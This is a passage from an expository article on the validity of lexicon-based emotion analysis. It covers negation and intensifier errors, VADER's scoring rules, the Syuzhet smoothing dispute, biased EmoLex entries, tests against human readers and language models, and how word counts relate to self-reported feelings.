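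| Irony | "Lovely, it's raining on our picnic again." | joy |
| Polite formula | "I'm afraid the kitchen has closed." | fear |
| Another person's emotion | "My sister is terrified of geese." | the writer's fear |

Intensifiers can produce false matches because some are on the word list themselves, even when they only strengthen the word next to them. EmoLex labels *bloody* with anger, disgust, fear and sadness, so calling a dinner *bloody good* raises all four counts. Words such as *slightly* cause a different error, because a plain percentage gives *slightly annoyed* the same weight as *annoyed*.

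Polite formulas are fairly easy to handle with phrases. The entry *afraid of* would match "I'm afraid of the dark" and not the sentence about the closed kitchen, but it would also miss "I was afraid." Hypotheticals are harder. In the sentence about the train, nobody is furious yet, but the writer may well be anxious, and a reader could reasonably count the sentence as emotional.

Whether the sentence about geese is a false match depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher studying a novel wants to count a character's fear, but one studying diary writers' moods wants to count only the writer's own. One crude filter keeps only matches that follow *I* within a few words. It accepts "I am terrified" and rejects "My sister is terrified", but it also accepts "I think my sister is terrified" and rejects "What a miserable day."

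Loughran and McDonald note that companies often present bad news by negating a positive word ("did not benefit") but rarely negate a negative one ("not downgraded"). They therefore checked only positive words for negation, and dropped a match if one of the three words before it was *no*, *not*, *none*, *neither*, *never* or *nobody*. The rule correctly drops "profitable" in "not profitable", but it also drops it in "not only profitable", where the word keeps its positive meaning.

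Dropping a negated match is safer than moving it to the opposite category, because "I'm not sad" does not mean that the writer is happy. Programs that use scores need a rule for how far negation shifts a word's score, such as the one in VADER.

### VADER's rules on one sentence

C. J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert published VADER in 2014 for social media posts. Its word scores run from −4 to 4, and its rules adjust them using nearby words and punctuation. For the sentence "The room was not very good, but the food was great!" the calculation is:

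| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score of *good* | | 1.900 |
| *Very* comes directly before it | 1.900 + 0.293 | 2.193 |
| *Not* is among the three words before it | 2.193 × −0.74 | −1.623 |
| It comes before *but* | −1.623 × 0.5 | −0.811 |
| Score of *great* | | 3.100 |
| It comes after *but* | 3.100 × 1.5 | 4.650 |
| Sum | −0.811 + 4.650 | 3.839 |
| One exclamation mark | 3.839 + 0.292 | 4.131 |

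The last step turns the sum x into the compound score:

compound = x / √(x² + 15) = 4.131 / √(4.131² + 15) = 0.73

Negation multiplies a word's score by −0.74 instead of −1 because *not good* is usually milder than *bad*. The rule for *but* is based on people's habit of putting the more important point second.

The rules make little difference to the score of the whole sentence. Adding the two word scores without any rules gives 5.0, which scales to 0.79. The rules matter more when the first half stands alone. "The room was not very good" scores −0.39 with them and 0.44 without them.

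VADER's negation rules depend on the distance between words, not on grammar. "I don't think the room was good" scores 0.44, the same as "The room was good", because *don't* is more than three words before *good*. In "Not now, I'm happy here", *not* is three words before *happy*, so VADER reverses the score and gives the sentence −0.46, even though it expresses happiness. Checking more words for a negation would correct the first sentence but produce more errors like the second.

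VADER also treats *hardly* as slightly weakening a nearby word, so "I was hardly happy" scores 0.53, only a little below "I was happy" at 0.57, though most people would read "I was hardly happy" as a complaint. Its rules also cannot detect the irony in "Lovely, it's raining on our picnic again".

### Do such errors matter over a whole novel?

In February 2015 Jockers released Syuzhet, a package for the programming language R that plots the emotional course of a novel. It scores every sentence as positive or negative, using one of three word lists or the Stanford parser, and then smooths the scores into a curve. Jockers used the curve to represent the plot and reported that novels have six, or possibly seven, basic shapes.

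Annie Swafford, who studies literature with computers, warned in March in *Problems with the Syuzhet Package* that the package "does not work as advertised". She objected that it split sentences in the wrong places, ignored negation, counted *well* and *like* as positive in any use, applied modern word lists to old novels, and missed satire. She also questioned the smoothing.

Jockers agreed that scores for single sentences were unreliable. All four methods rated "Syuzhet is not beautiful" as positive. But he argued that the errors hardly matter for a plot, because novelists seldom leave the reader with one ambiguous sentence. In his example, "She was not ugly. She was exceedingly beautiful", the second sentence makes up for a wrong score on the first.

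To test the idea, Jockers marked every sentence of James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* as positive, negative or neutral. His post *My Sentiments (Exactly?)* reports how often each word list agreed with him. Bing and AFINN are lists of positive and negative words, and from EmoLex he used the positive and negative labels.

| Unit compared | Bing | AFINN | EmoLex |
|---|---|---|---|
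| Single sentences | 84% | 80% | 50% |
| 100 equal parts | 73% | 77% | 58% |
| 20 equal parts | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Smoothed curve, default setting | 73% | 74% | 86% |
| Smoothed curve, more detail | 87% | 93% | 90% |

The EmoLex results support his argument, since they matched his ratings on half the sentences but on 18 of the 20 long parts. The results for the other two lists support it less well, because Bing did slightly worse on long parts than on sentences and AFINN only slightly better. The best and worst lists differed by only two of the 20 parts. The test also used only one novel and one reader, who had written the program. The percentages for the curves are particularly hard to interpret, because two smooth curves with few bends can agree over long stretches once they roughly line up.

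The dispute then turned to the smoothing, which has nothing to do with word lists. Syuzhet used a filter from signal processing that treats a text as a loop. Schmidt (2015), in *Commodius vici of recirculation*, showed that this forces the end of the curve to meet its beginning. An ordinary moving average of an invented plot that rises from −5 to 5 gives a rising line, but the filter pulled the two ends together. The curve for a story that starts in misery and finishes in triumph would therefore miss the story's most important feature, the difference between its beginning and its end.

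Swafford found another problem with the filter in the graph of Joyce's novel, where the smooth curve peaked just where the sentence scores dipped most sharply. Jockers replied that the dip was the scene in which a priest beats Stephen, the main character, and that this scene is minor compared with the long passages about hell in the middle of the book. When he set the filter to keep more detail, the dip came back. His reading of the novel is reasonable, but the shape of the curve depended on the filter's setting, and he judged the setting by whether the curve matched the plot he already had in mind.

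Underwood (2015), in *why its hard for syuzhet to be right or wrong yet*, thought the argument premature because Jockers had not yet published a thesis to test. After experimenting with artificial data, he accepted that the filter could behave strangely around extreme values and at the edges. Jockers, in *Resurrecting a Low Pass Filter (well, kind of)*, recalls acknowledging on April 6 that the filter was not working satisfactorily. A later correction pads the ends of the text. Jockers's talk abstract in *Sentiment Analysis as Proxy for Plot* (2016) describes how he checked the package against 167,034 sentences coded by people and used the same sentences to build a new word list for fiction.

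The dispute discredited the first filter but did not settle how much the word errors matter. Jockers's argument is plausible for errors scattered through a text, because nearby sentences can outweigh them, but it fails where errors cluster. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* is ironic from start to finish, so it has no sincere sentences to offset the errors, and Jockers admits that his program scores its words by their literal meanings. Matches on a name like *Harry* also cluster, because the name recurs in scenes where the character appears.

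### Wrong and prejudiced entries

Some lexicon entries are themselves wrong, and reading the surrounding sentence won't correct them. EmoLex lists *mosque* under anger, and *lesbian* and *fat* under disgust and sadness. If a 200-word article about a mosque's open day uses the word *mosque* eight times, at least 4% of its words will count as anger words, however friendly the article is. In a comparison of two online communities, the one that talks more about lesbians will appear more disgusted and sadder.

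Other entries are merely strange, such as *tree*, which is labelled with anger, anticipation, disgust, joy, surprise and trust. Mohammad accepts that lexicons of this size contain some clearly wrong entries and some that reflect the labellers' prejudices. He thinks the prejudiced entries can be useful in research on prejudice, but advises removing them where they could do harm.

Zad and colleagues tried to correct the whole lexicon. They set aside its 9,719 words without an emotion label, which left 4,463, and then worked in three steps:

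1. They looked up each word in WordNet and made a separate entry for each part of speech it can have. *Console* became a noun, the piece of furniture, and a verb, to comfort. This produced 6,166 entries.
2. A program compared each entry with WordNet-Affect, the older list that spread labels to synonyms. It marked an entry as probably emotional if WordNet-Affect labelled the word, a synonym of its main sense, or a word in the definition of that sense. Of the 6,166 entries, 2,328 passed.
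3. Two of the researchers checked every entry by hand, including the 3,838 that had failed, using dictionary definitions and examples of real usage.

The researchers finally marked 2,480 of the 6,166 entries (40%) as neutral. Most of these had failed the automatic test, but 371 had passed it. The test alone would have been a poor replacement for reading, because the researchers also kept an emotion label on 1,729 entries that had failed it.

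They then tested three versions of the lexicon in an existing program that identifies emotions in fairy tales. They used sentences on which two readers had fully agreed, and left out trust and anticipation because the readers had not marked them.

| Version of EmoLex | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, split by part of speech | 0.466 | 0.408 | 0.435 |
| Only entries that passed the automatic test | 0.510 | 0.418 | 0.460 |
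| After checking by hand | 0.545 | 0.435 | 0.484 |

Recall rose even though the corrected lists are shorter. This can happen when a program has to name the right emotion and not just flag a passage, because a false match may lead it to the wrong label. F1 rose from 0.279 to 0.406 for fear, but only from 0.297 to 0.308 for anger. Overall, the corrected lexicon still got about half its labels wrong on sentences chosen because readers found them clear.

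The 40% is not an error rate for EmoLex. Many of the neutral entries came from splitting words by part of speech, such as the noun *console*, where the original label fits the verb. Zad and colleagues also used a narrower idea of emotion than Mohammad and Turney did. They count the fear labels on *ambulance* and *biopsy* as simple errors, but EmoLex is meant to record associations, and many people associate a biopsy with fear. The anger label on *mosque* is different because it attaches hostility to a religious building and its visitors, so an analyst could sensibly remove *mosque* and keep *biopsy*. The audit also did not check the 9,719 unlabelled words, so it couldn't find emotions that the original workers had missed.

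### Removing false matches

The easiest check is to list the most frequent matches in the corpus, which catches bad stems. Mohammad recommends doing this before any analysis, and it takes little time because a few words usually account for most of the matches. In the reports Loughran and McDonald studied, the 30 most frequent of the 4,187 words on the General Inquirer's list accounted for 58.7% of its matches. They regarded only five of those 30 as negative in finance.

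Deleting the other 25 would remove about 49.6% of all matches, every one of them false by their classification. True matches were 26.2% of the original total, so the precision of the shortened list would be

0.262 / (1 − 0.496) = 0.52

An afternoon of reading would therefore double the precision, from 26% to 52%. Removing the remaining errors takes far longer because they are spread over thousands of rarer words.

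A list for the whole corpus can hide a word that matters only in one part of it. *Mine* is not among the 30 most frequent words in company reports overall, but it dominates some mining companies' scores. Researchers should therefore make a separate list for each group or period they compare. For the pager messages, hourly lists would have shown *critical* becoming the dominant match as the day went on. It also helps to read a few dozen occurrences of each leading word. The message about the server shows that *critical* did not express anger there, though it seems a reasonable anger word on its own.

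Deleting a word from the list also removes its true matches. Without *critical*, an anger list misses "My father was critical of everything I did." The loss is acceptable if most of the word's matches in the corpus being studied do not express the emotion.

Pruning can also let researchers choose the result they want, because someone who deletes words after seeing the results can keep deleting until a trend appears. For Loughran and McDonald, one advantage of the General Inquirer's list is that the researcher has no control over what is on it. When researchers do prune a list, it is safer to decide on the deletions before seeing the results, use the same shortened list for every text, and publish both the deleted words and the results from the full list. The choice of words can matter a great deal, since in comparisons of well-being between US counties a few very common words were enough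 to reverse the results.

An alternative to deletion is to give common words less weight. Loughran and McDonald used this formula for a word in a particular report:

weight = (1 + log n) / (1 + log a) × log(N / d)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the report, a is the average count of the words in that report, N is the number of reports, and d is the number of reports containing the word. The second factor is log(1/0.9), or about 0.1, for a word found in 90% of reports and log(100), or 4.6, for a word found in 1%. With these weights, the General Inquirer's list and the financial list gave broadly similar results. The method needs no decisions about individual words, but it doesn't separate true matches from false ones. It lowers the weight of *loss* along with that of *tax*, and it probably leaves *mine* with a high second factor, because few companies outside mining use the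 word.

Identifying each word's sense automatically would address the cause more directly. A simple version labels each word's part of speech, which separates "a kind man" from "what kind of soup". It cannot separate a footballer's shot from a doctor's shot, since both are nouns, or the two uses of *critical*, since both are adjectives. Zad and colleagues attribute many of EmoLex's errors to its lack of part-of-speech labels, but they also cite a study of another lexicon which found that adding them can make emotion detection worse.

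Full sense identification uses the surrounding words to choose among a word's dictionary meanings. The lexicon must then have a separate label for each meaning. The original EmoLex data could serve for this, but most lists have only one score per word. The program that chooses the meaning would also make mistakes. Even if it made none, "I was never angry with you" would still be in the anger count, because *angry* has its usual meaning there. A language model can often interpret such a sentence correctly, but a researcher who runs a model on every sentence could also have it label the emotion directly. The lexicon's remaining advantage is then that anyone can look up why a word was counted.

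## Do the counts match what readers see in a text?

Researchers check a program's counts by asking people to read a sample of the texts, then comparing the readers' judgements with the counts. They need this check because anyone can look up why the program counted a word, but that does not show whether the count is right.

### How to test a lexicon against readers

The researcher draws a sample, ideally at random, and divides it into units such as sentences, posts or articles. Several people read each unit and mark the emotions they find in it, without seeing the program's output. The researcher then combines their answers into one label for each unit, for example by majority vote, and runs the lexicon on the same units. With a category lexicon, a sentence usually counts as angry if it contains at least one anger word.

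When an emotion is rare, measuring recall on a random sample takes a lot of reading. The estimate depends only on the sentences that express the emotion, and it takes about 100 of them to get within ten percentage points. In one random sample of German political sentences, readers saw disgust in 3.2%, so finding 100 such sentences would mean reading about 3,100. Researchers therefore often select sentences that are likely to be emotional, but this can favour one of the programs in the test.

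The usual score for yes-or-no labels is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. For a program with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.11, the ordinary average is 0.43 but the F1 is 0.19.

An F1 score is hard to judge without knowing how common the emotion is. If half of all sentences are angry, a program that flags every sentence has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, even though it does nothing to tell angry sentences from the rest. If 3% are angry, the same program scores 0.06. So an F1 of 0.3, which is poor for a common emotion, is respectable for a rare one.

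When both the readers and the program give scores, researchers usually report a correlation instead. It shows whether the texts that readers rate as more pleasant also get higher scores from the program, but not whether all the program's scores are too high by the same amount.

### Readers disagree too

Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues took 2,640 posts from Vent, the network whose users label their own posts, and asked five readers to label each one from a list of 88 emotions. On average, only 1.81 of the five chose the most popular answer. When the researchers grouped the 88 emotions into nine categories, the figure rose to 2.95. Most readers could agree that a post was sad, for example, but not on the kind of sadness.

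A program cannot agree with all the readers if they disagree with one another. Suppose two people each mark 100 of 1,000 posts as angry, and 60 posts are marked by both. If the first person's labels are the standard, the second person's labels have a precision and recall of 60%, and so an F1 of 0.60. A program that scores 0.60 against the same standard matches it as well as the second person does. A program can score higher if the standard combines many readers' labels, because their quirks partly cancel out.

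For correlations, the limit can be calculated. If the ratings of any two readers correlate at r, the average of k readers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and no program should be expected to correlate with that average above the square root of this number. With five readers and r = 0.4, the reliability is 0.77 and the limit is 0.88. Tests that don't report how well readers agreed leave it unclear how much of a program's shortfall is its own fault.

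### Eight emotions in German political text

*Creating and Comparing Dictionary, Word Embedding, and Transformer-Based Models* (Widmann and Wich, 2022) gives the most detailed comparison for separate emotions. It uses sentences from speeches in the German parliament and from political parties' Facebook posts. Online workers who had passed a short quiz marked each sentence for eight emotions, and a sentence counted as angry if at least one worker saw anger in it.

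Widmann and Wich tested five programs. Two were the German versions of EmoLex and LIWC. The third was ed8, a lexicon of 20,582 terms that they built for German politics by sorting an existing list of positive and negative words into emotions. The fourth averaged the word vectors of each sentence and passed the result to a small neural network. The fifth was ELECTRA, a larger neural network that represents each word in its context. They trained both networks on about 9,000 of the labelled sentences.

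Their first test favoured ed8 because they had used ed8 to select 80% of the sentences. They then repeated the test on 9,722 new sentences chosen at random. The table gives the F1 scores from the second test for the five emotions that EmoLex shares with ed8. The "flag all" column, calculated from their counts, gives the score a program would get by flagging every sentence.

| Emotion | Share of sentences | Flag all | EmoLex | LIWC | ed8 | Word vectors | ELECTRA |
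|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 50.0% | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Fear | 14.6% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Disgust | 3.2% | 0.06 | 0.07 | – | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Sadness | 12.7% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Joy | 12.4% | 0.22 | 0.13 | – | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The average F1 over all eight emotions was 0.29 for ed8, 0.39 for the word vectors and 0.58 for ELECTRA. In the first test, ed8 had averaged 0.49 and ELECTRA 0.67. Selecting the sentences for that test with ed8 had therefore hidden much of the gap between the two. It had also made ed8 look far better at finding anger, since its recall was 46% in the first test but 16% in the second.

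The ready-made lexicons rarely did better than flagging every sentence, mostly because their recall was low. EmoLex found only 6% of the angry sentences, but 73% of the sentences it flagged were angry, compared with 50% of all sentences. Its matches carry some information about anger, which may be enough for comparing averages over many texts, but they are of little use for finding the angry sentences. Its German version was made with Google Translate, so these results are weak evidence about the English original.

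Half of all sentences is a lot of anger, even for politics. The instructions told workers that anger includes dissatisfaction and strong criticism, which opposition parties express for a living, and one worker's vote was enough. To see how much the number of workers mattered, Widmann and Wich took 5,000 sentences that ten people had labelled and recalculated the scores with fewer of them:

| Workers per sentence | ed8 precision for anger | ed8 recall | ed8 F1 | ELECTRA F1 |
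|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

When one worker judges the texts, 60% of ed8's anger matches are false. When ten workers judge them and a single vote for anger is enough, only 22% are false. Precision therefore depends heavily on how many people the researcher asks and how their answers are combined. This choice also explains part of ELECTRA's lead over ed8, because ELECTRA was trained on labels that needed only one vote in five and so flagged anger freely. But ELECTRA was still ahead for every emotion even when both were compared with a single worker's judgements.

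ed8's recall stayed at or below 20% throughout, so the generous definition of anger does not explain why it missed so much. Political anger often has no anger word in it. A speaker who asks how much longer the government intends to sleep is plainly angry, and no reasonable list would include *sleep*.

### News, and lists that disagree with one another

Studies of news have mostly measured positive and negative tone rather than separate emotions. Economic news ought to be an easy case, because nearly everyone thinks rising unemployment is bad. *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2020) compared five ready-made Dutch tools, including LIWC and a Dutch version of ANEW, with hand-coded economic news. The tools overlapped little with one another and agreed no better with the coders on headlines than on full articles. A small list written for economic news did as well as the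 large established ones, because the relevance of the words mattered more than their number. Boukes and colleagues concluded that the ready-made tools were mostly unsuitable for research, at least on this material.

van Atteveldt and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis*, reached a similar result with Dutch economic headlines. Human coders did best and trained classifiers came second. None of the dictionaries, as researchers in this field often call lexicons, came close to an acceptable level.

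Researchers can test lexicons without readers by comparing them with one another. If two lists are supposed to measure the same thing but give unrelated results, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that both are right, because lists that borrowed words from each other can share mistakes. Boukes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which English tools correlated at only 0.33 on average.

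Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries*, found far less agreement. They calculated 37 scores from eight dictionaries for 2.2 million *New York Times* articles published between 1980 and 2006. The median correlation was 0.067 between positive scores and 0.096 between negative ones.

These medians make the disagreement look worse than it is. Five of the 14 positive scores come from a dictionary of moral values, which counts words for values such as loyalty and fairness, and 55 of the 91 positive pairs include at least one of those five. The negative scores include separate lists for anger, sadness and anxiety, which wouldn't be expected to agree closely. The low medians are good evidence that these scores are not interchangeable, but they do not show that two lists of positive emotion words would be unrelated.

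Some of the correlations are misleadingly high. The General Inquirer's positive and negative scores correlated at 0.85, far higher than expected if one measured good news and the other bad. Chan and colleagues used its raw counts, which both rise with article length. Dividing by the number of words, as LIWC does, would remove most of this effect.

To show what a researcher could do with so many scores, they then tested each one to see whether days with unusually positive or negative news helped to predict unusually high or low approval of the US president. Nine of the 37 scores gave a statistically significant result, where chance alone would produce about two. But the length of the articles also predicted approval. Six of the nine scores had not been adjusted for length, and after adjustment only one of the six remained significant. That score counts words such as *war* and *attack*, so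 it probably measures how much conflict was in the news.

A researcher who tried all 37 and published one of the nine would have a convincing paper without a reliable finding. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against testing one hypothesis with several dictionaries. But the danger comes from choosing among the results. Someone who names two or three suitable lists in advance and reports every result gives readers useful information, especially if the lists disagree.

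### A lexicon with almost perfect scores

Saad, Langlois and Smaïli (2025) report the most favourable figures for lexicons in *Cross-lingual Opinions and Emotions Mining in Comparable Documents*. They wanted to compare the emotions in English and Arabic news, and first tested WordNet-Affect, the lexicon that spreads labels to synonyms, on 100 random news sentences. Its F1 ranged from 0.81 for anger to 1.0 for surprise, and they concluded that it can be reliable for identifying emotions.

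The sample is too small to support this. For disgust, they report a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.98. The program therefore mislabeled two of the 100 sentences, both of them disgust sentences that it missed. Those two were a quarter of the disgust sentences, so there were only eight, and a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 41% to 93%. The same arithmetic gives about 15 sentences for fear and 27 for anger. The number for surprise can't be calculated, because a perfect score could come from any number of sentences, even one.

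The labelling is a bigger problem. One person labelled all 100 sentences, so we can't tell whether a second reader would have agreed. The paper's example of a labelled sentence begins "Shock and deep sadness in the country", and the reader marked it as surprise and sadness. If the reader mainly looked for words like these, as a lexicon count does, the two would naturally agree. This is only a guess about how the reader worked, but it would explain the perfect score for surprise, even though the EmoLex workers rejected a third of WordNet-Affect's words for that emotion.

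The study is also older than its date suggests, since the newest work it cites is from 2016. Its figures fit the possibility that WordNet-Affect may do well on news sentences that name emotions. But they don't outweigh the German results, which come from almost a hundred times as many sentences, with at least five readers for each.

### Language models as readers

Unlike ELECTRA, which had to be trained on thousands of labelled sentences, a large language model can answer a question such as "Does this post express anger?" without further training. Steve Rathje and colleagues, in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (2024), tested three of OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, on 47,925 tweets and news headlines in 12 languages. People had already labelled these texts for qualities such as sentiment, emotion and offensiveness. The models' answers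 correlated with the human labels at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for English dictionaries.

Those models are several generations old. Newer ones are much more capable, so the gap on single texts has probably widened, although disagreement among readers limits how far it can grow. Old test sets, like published word ratings, may be in a model's training data, so the same caution applies.

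Lexicon builders now accept that trained classifiers and language models judge the anger in a single utterance more accurately than lexicons do. Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025) say so in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, which Mohammad co-wrote. They defend lexicons for tracking changes across large collections, where they consider the accuracy sufficient.

### Reasons to keep using a lexicon

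One reason is that a researcher can list every match and see which words produced a result. Pury could trace the apparent rise in anger on September 11 to a single pager because the lexicon provided a list of words to search for. A researcher can ask a language model to explain a label, but the explanation may not describe how the model arrived at that label.

A company report full of *tax* and *costs* gets the wrong score even if readers can see why. Being able to check the matches helps only if someone does so and corrects the list. The matches also don't show which passages the lexicon missed, and EmoLex missed 94% of the anger in the German sentences. The argument for transparency is therefore strongest for studies of the words themselves, such as whether politicians use more anger words than they used to. These studies measure the use of a known list of words, so a word missing from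 the list doesn't count as a missed emotion.

The same lexicon will also give the same count for the same text in ten years, whereas the supplier of an online model may change or withdraw it. This matters most for long-running measurements. If a monthly index of anger jumps in the month when the supplier updates the model, researchers can't easily tell whether the public or the model has changed. They can avoid this problem with a model like ELECTRA, which they can download, keep and run again with the same settings. Lexicons change too, as LIWC did when it moved many words from positive emotion to positive tone, so researchers have to keep the old version whether they use a lexicon or a model.

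Lexicons have the clearest cost advantage when the collection is enormous. Wahle and colleagues used word lists and simple text patterns to label more than 400 million texts, including tweets, blog posts and five-word fragments of books. Running a large model on all of them would cost far more, but many questions need only a sample. For example, a researcher could estimate the average anger in a collection by running the model on 10,000 randomly chosen texts. Lexicons keep their advantage when the study needs a score for every text, or divides the collection into so many places and days that a sample would leave too few texts in each.

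Checking a lexicon, as Boukes, Chan and their colleagues all recommend, also adds to its cost. Widmann and Wich paid €3,450 for their first 10,000 labelled sentences, but they needed that many mainly for training, and a check needs fewer. At their price of six cents per judgement, five judgements on each of 500 sentences would cost €150, plus a little for quality control. Most projects could afford that, though 500 random sentences would include only about 16 expressing disgust.

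van der Veen and Bleich (2024), in *The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning*, accept that lexicons may be less accurate but argue that they carry over better from one subject to another. A classifier trained on film reviews may indeed fail on parliamentary speeches, and a lexicon needs no training examples for either. But only the rule stays the same from one subject to the next. Its accuracy can collapse, as it did when Loughran and McDonald applied the General Inquirer to company reports. The argument was stronger when every new subject required a newly trained classifier. Language models that work from an instruction have weakened it.

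Öhman (2021) argues in *The Validity of Lexicon-based Sentiment Analysis in Interdisciplinary Research* that a lexicon's accuracy should be judged by its usefulness, particularly where neither close reading nor machine learning is feasible. This standard is sensible for exploration, such as when a historian with 50,000 letters uses a list of grief words to decide which to read first. It is risky for a published comparison, because a lexicon that misses more of one group's anger than another's can produce a clear and interesting difference that isn't real.

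None of these arguments justifies using a lexicon alone when a decision depends on a single text. If a helpline wants to identify messages from frightened people, a word list that misses four in five of them is the wrong tool, even if its matches are easy to explain.

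## Do the counts match what people report feeling?

Researchers ask writers how they feel, because readers can tell whether a message sounds frightened but not whether its writer was. Some studies use a single questionnaire, while others send prompts to people's phones several times a day, a method called experience sampling. The researchers then check whether people who report feeling worse use more negative emotion words, or whether the same person uses more of them when feeling worse.

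### From a feeling to a count

The count misses a feeling if the person says or writes nothing, doesn't let the feeling show, or expresses it in words that aren't on the list.

How often people talk varies with their mood. Sun, Schwartz and colleagues recorded students' everyday speech and asked them to rate their emotions from 1 to 5 (*The Language of Well-Being*, 2020). Positive emotion averaged 3.62 in the periods when the students talked enough to analyse, but 3.46 across all their reports. A study of their speech therefore misses some of their unhappier hours.

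People also choose what to share. *Once more with feeling*, an analysis of millions of Facebook posts that users had tagged with a feeling, found that people with larger and more varied networks of friends shared fewer emotions. People also use some emotion words out of custom, so a man who posts about a colleague's funeral may write *sad* and *loss* even if he barely knew her. Other emotion words describe someone else's feelings, as when a calm mother writes about her son's exam nerves. Norms also vary between groups. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, suggest that counts of emotion words may underestimate the well-being of Asian Americans, who tend to prefer calmer emotions.

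The word list also introduces errors of its own. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which three people checked 1,000 of LIWC's emotion-word matches in context and judged that about 30% did not convey the intended emotion.

Fan, Varamesh and colleagues (2018), in *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?*, note evidence that naming an emotion can weaken it. Someone who has just posted "I'm so angry" may therefore be slightly less angry by the time they fill in a questionnaire. Questionnaires are also imperfect, because people looking back on a long period tend to remember its most intense moment and its end.

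Modest losses at each step can leave little at the end. If each step depends only on the one before and the relationships are linear, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 between feeling and what a person writes about, 0.7 between that and the words used, 0.7 between the words and the count, and 0.7 between the feeling and the questionnaire:

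0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

A weak correlation between counts and self-reports therefore doesn't show which step failed. To find out, researchers need another measure, such as the judgement of people who read or hear the same material.

### Facebook posts and everyday speech

Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, combined four experience-sampling studies of 311 young adults in all. They compared how people felt during the day with the number of LIWC emotion words in their Facebook posts, and neither measure predicted the other. But when judges read the posts and rated how emotional they were, the ratings did predict people's feelings in every analysis, so the posts contained information about feelings that the word counts missed.

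Kross and colleagues also simulated having many more observations. Statistically significant relationships appeared, but in three of the six models these relationships were in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. Significance means little in very large samples, because even a correlation of 0.01 passes the usual test with about 38,400 independent observations.

In their main analysis, Sun and colleagues studied the speech of 185 students at Washington University in St. Louis who wore a recorder for about a week. The recorder captured 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. Four times a day, the students rated their emotions during the past hour, and the researchers ran LIWC on what each student said in the three hours around that report. This gave 1,579 matched pairs of reports and transcripts.

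The estimated relationships between word use and reported emotion were almost exactly zero. The standardised coefficient was 0.00 for positive words and positive emotion (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.05) and 0.01 for negative words and negative emotion (−0.05 to 0.07). A coefficient of 0.01 means that a rise of one standard deviation in negative word use went with a rise of 0.01 standard deviations in reported negative emotion. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a strong relationship in this group.

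Other people listened to the recordings and rated the students' emotions without seeing the students' own ratings. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately on positive emotion (0.37) and weakly on negative emotion (0.16). This agreement supports the self-reports. But it is weaker evidence against the word list than the judges' ratings of Facebook posts, because the listeners could hear laughter and tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out.

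The short transcripts, with a median of 149 words, may explain part of this result but can't explain all of it. If 2% of a student's words are negative, a transcript of that length contains three negative words on average, but chance alone would produce one or none in about 20% of transcripts and five or more in about 18%. That variation would hide a modest effect of mood. But when the researchers compared students with one another, using an average of nearly 2,500 words each, the correlations were still only 0.02 for positive emotion and −0.03 for negative emotion.

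How much students talked was more closely related to their mood than LIWC's emotion words were. They spoke more when they felt happier (0.20) and reported less positive emotion when they talked about mathematics. Sun and colleagues ran many comparisons and present most of the results as ideas for later studies. These two results survived a correction for the number of tests.

### Comparing one person with another

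Several studies test only whether unhappier people use different words on average. A lexicon's counts could reflect that difference and still not change when someone has a bad day.

*Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) reports correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 between emotion words and self-reported emotion among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. A correlation of 0.2 means that word use accounts for 4% of the variation in reported emotion.

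Counts of negative words have matched people's reported feelings somewhat better than counts of positive words. *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being?* (Liu, Tov and colleagues) found no correlation between positive expressions on Facebook and life satisfaction, but negative expressions from the previous nine to ten months were related to it. *Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015), a study of 201 adults in northern Italy, found that people with more symptoms of depression and anxiety expressed negative emotions more often on Facebook. Positive words may be less informative because people often use them in greetings, thanks and congratulations.

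Average word counts can also miss a link with depression that appears in how much the counts vary. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* covers 29 Facebook users, whose average use of positive and negative words was unrelated to depression severity. But users with more symptoms varied more from post to post in their use of negative words. This variation shared 19% of its variance with depression severity, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, though with 29 people the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

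### When people describe their feelings on request

Word counts match reported feelings better when researchers ask people to talk about how they feel. Hartnagel, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues studied 30 hospital patients in Mannheim during an acute episode of depression (*Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity*, 2024). Their treatment included staying awake for 36 hours, which can relieve depression quickly, so their moods were likely to change a good deal within days. Two or three times a day for up to 26 days, the patients rated their mood on a smartphone and recorded a 10-to-20-second video describing their current feelings.

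The researchers analysed 744 pairs of ratings and recordings with the German version of LIWC. The standardised coefficients compare each patient with his or her own average:

| Self-report | Positive emotion words | Negative emotion words |
|---|---|---|
| Depression severity | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| Positive feelings | 0.16 | −0.18 |
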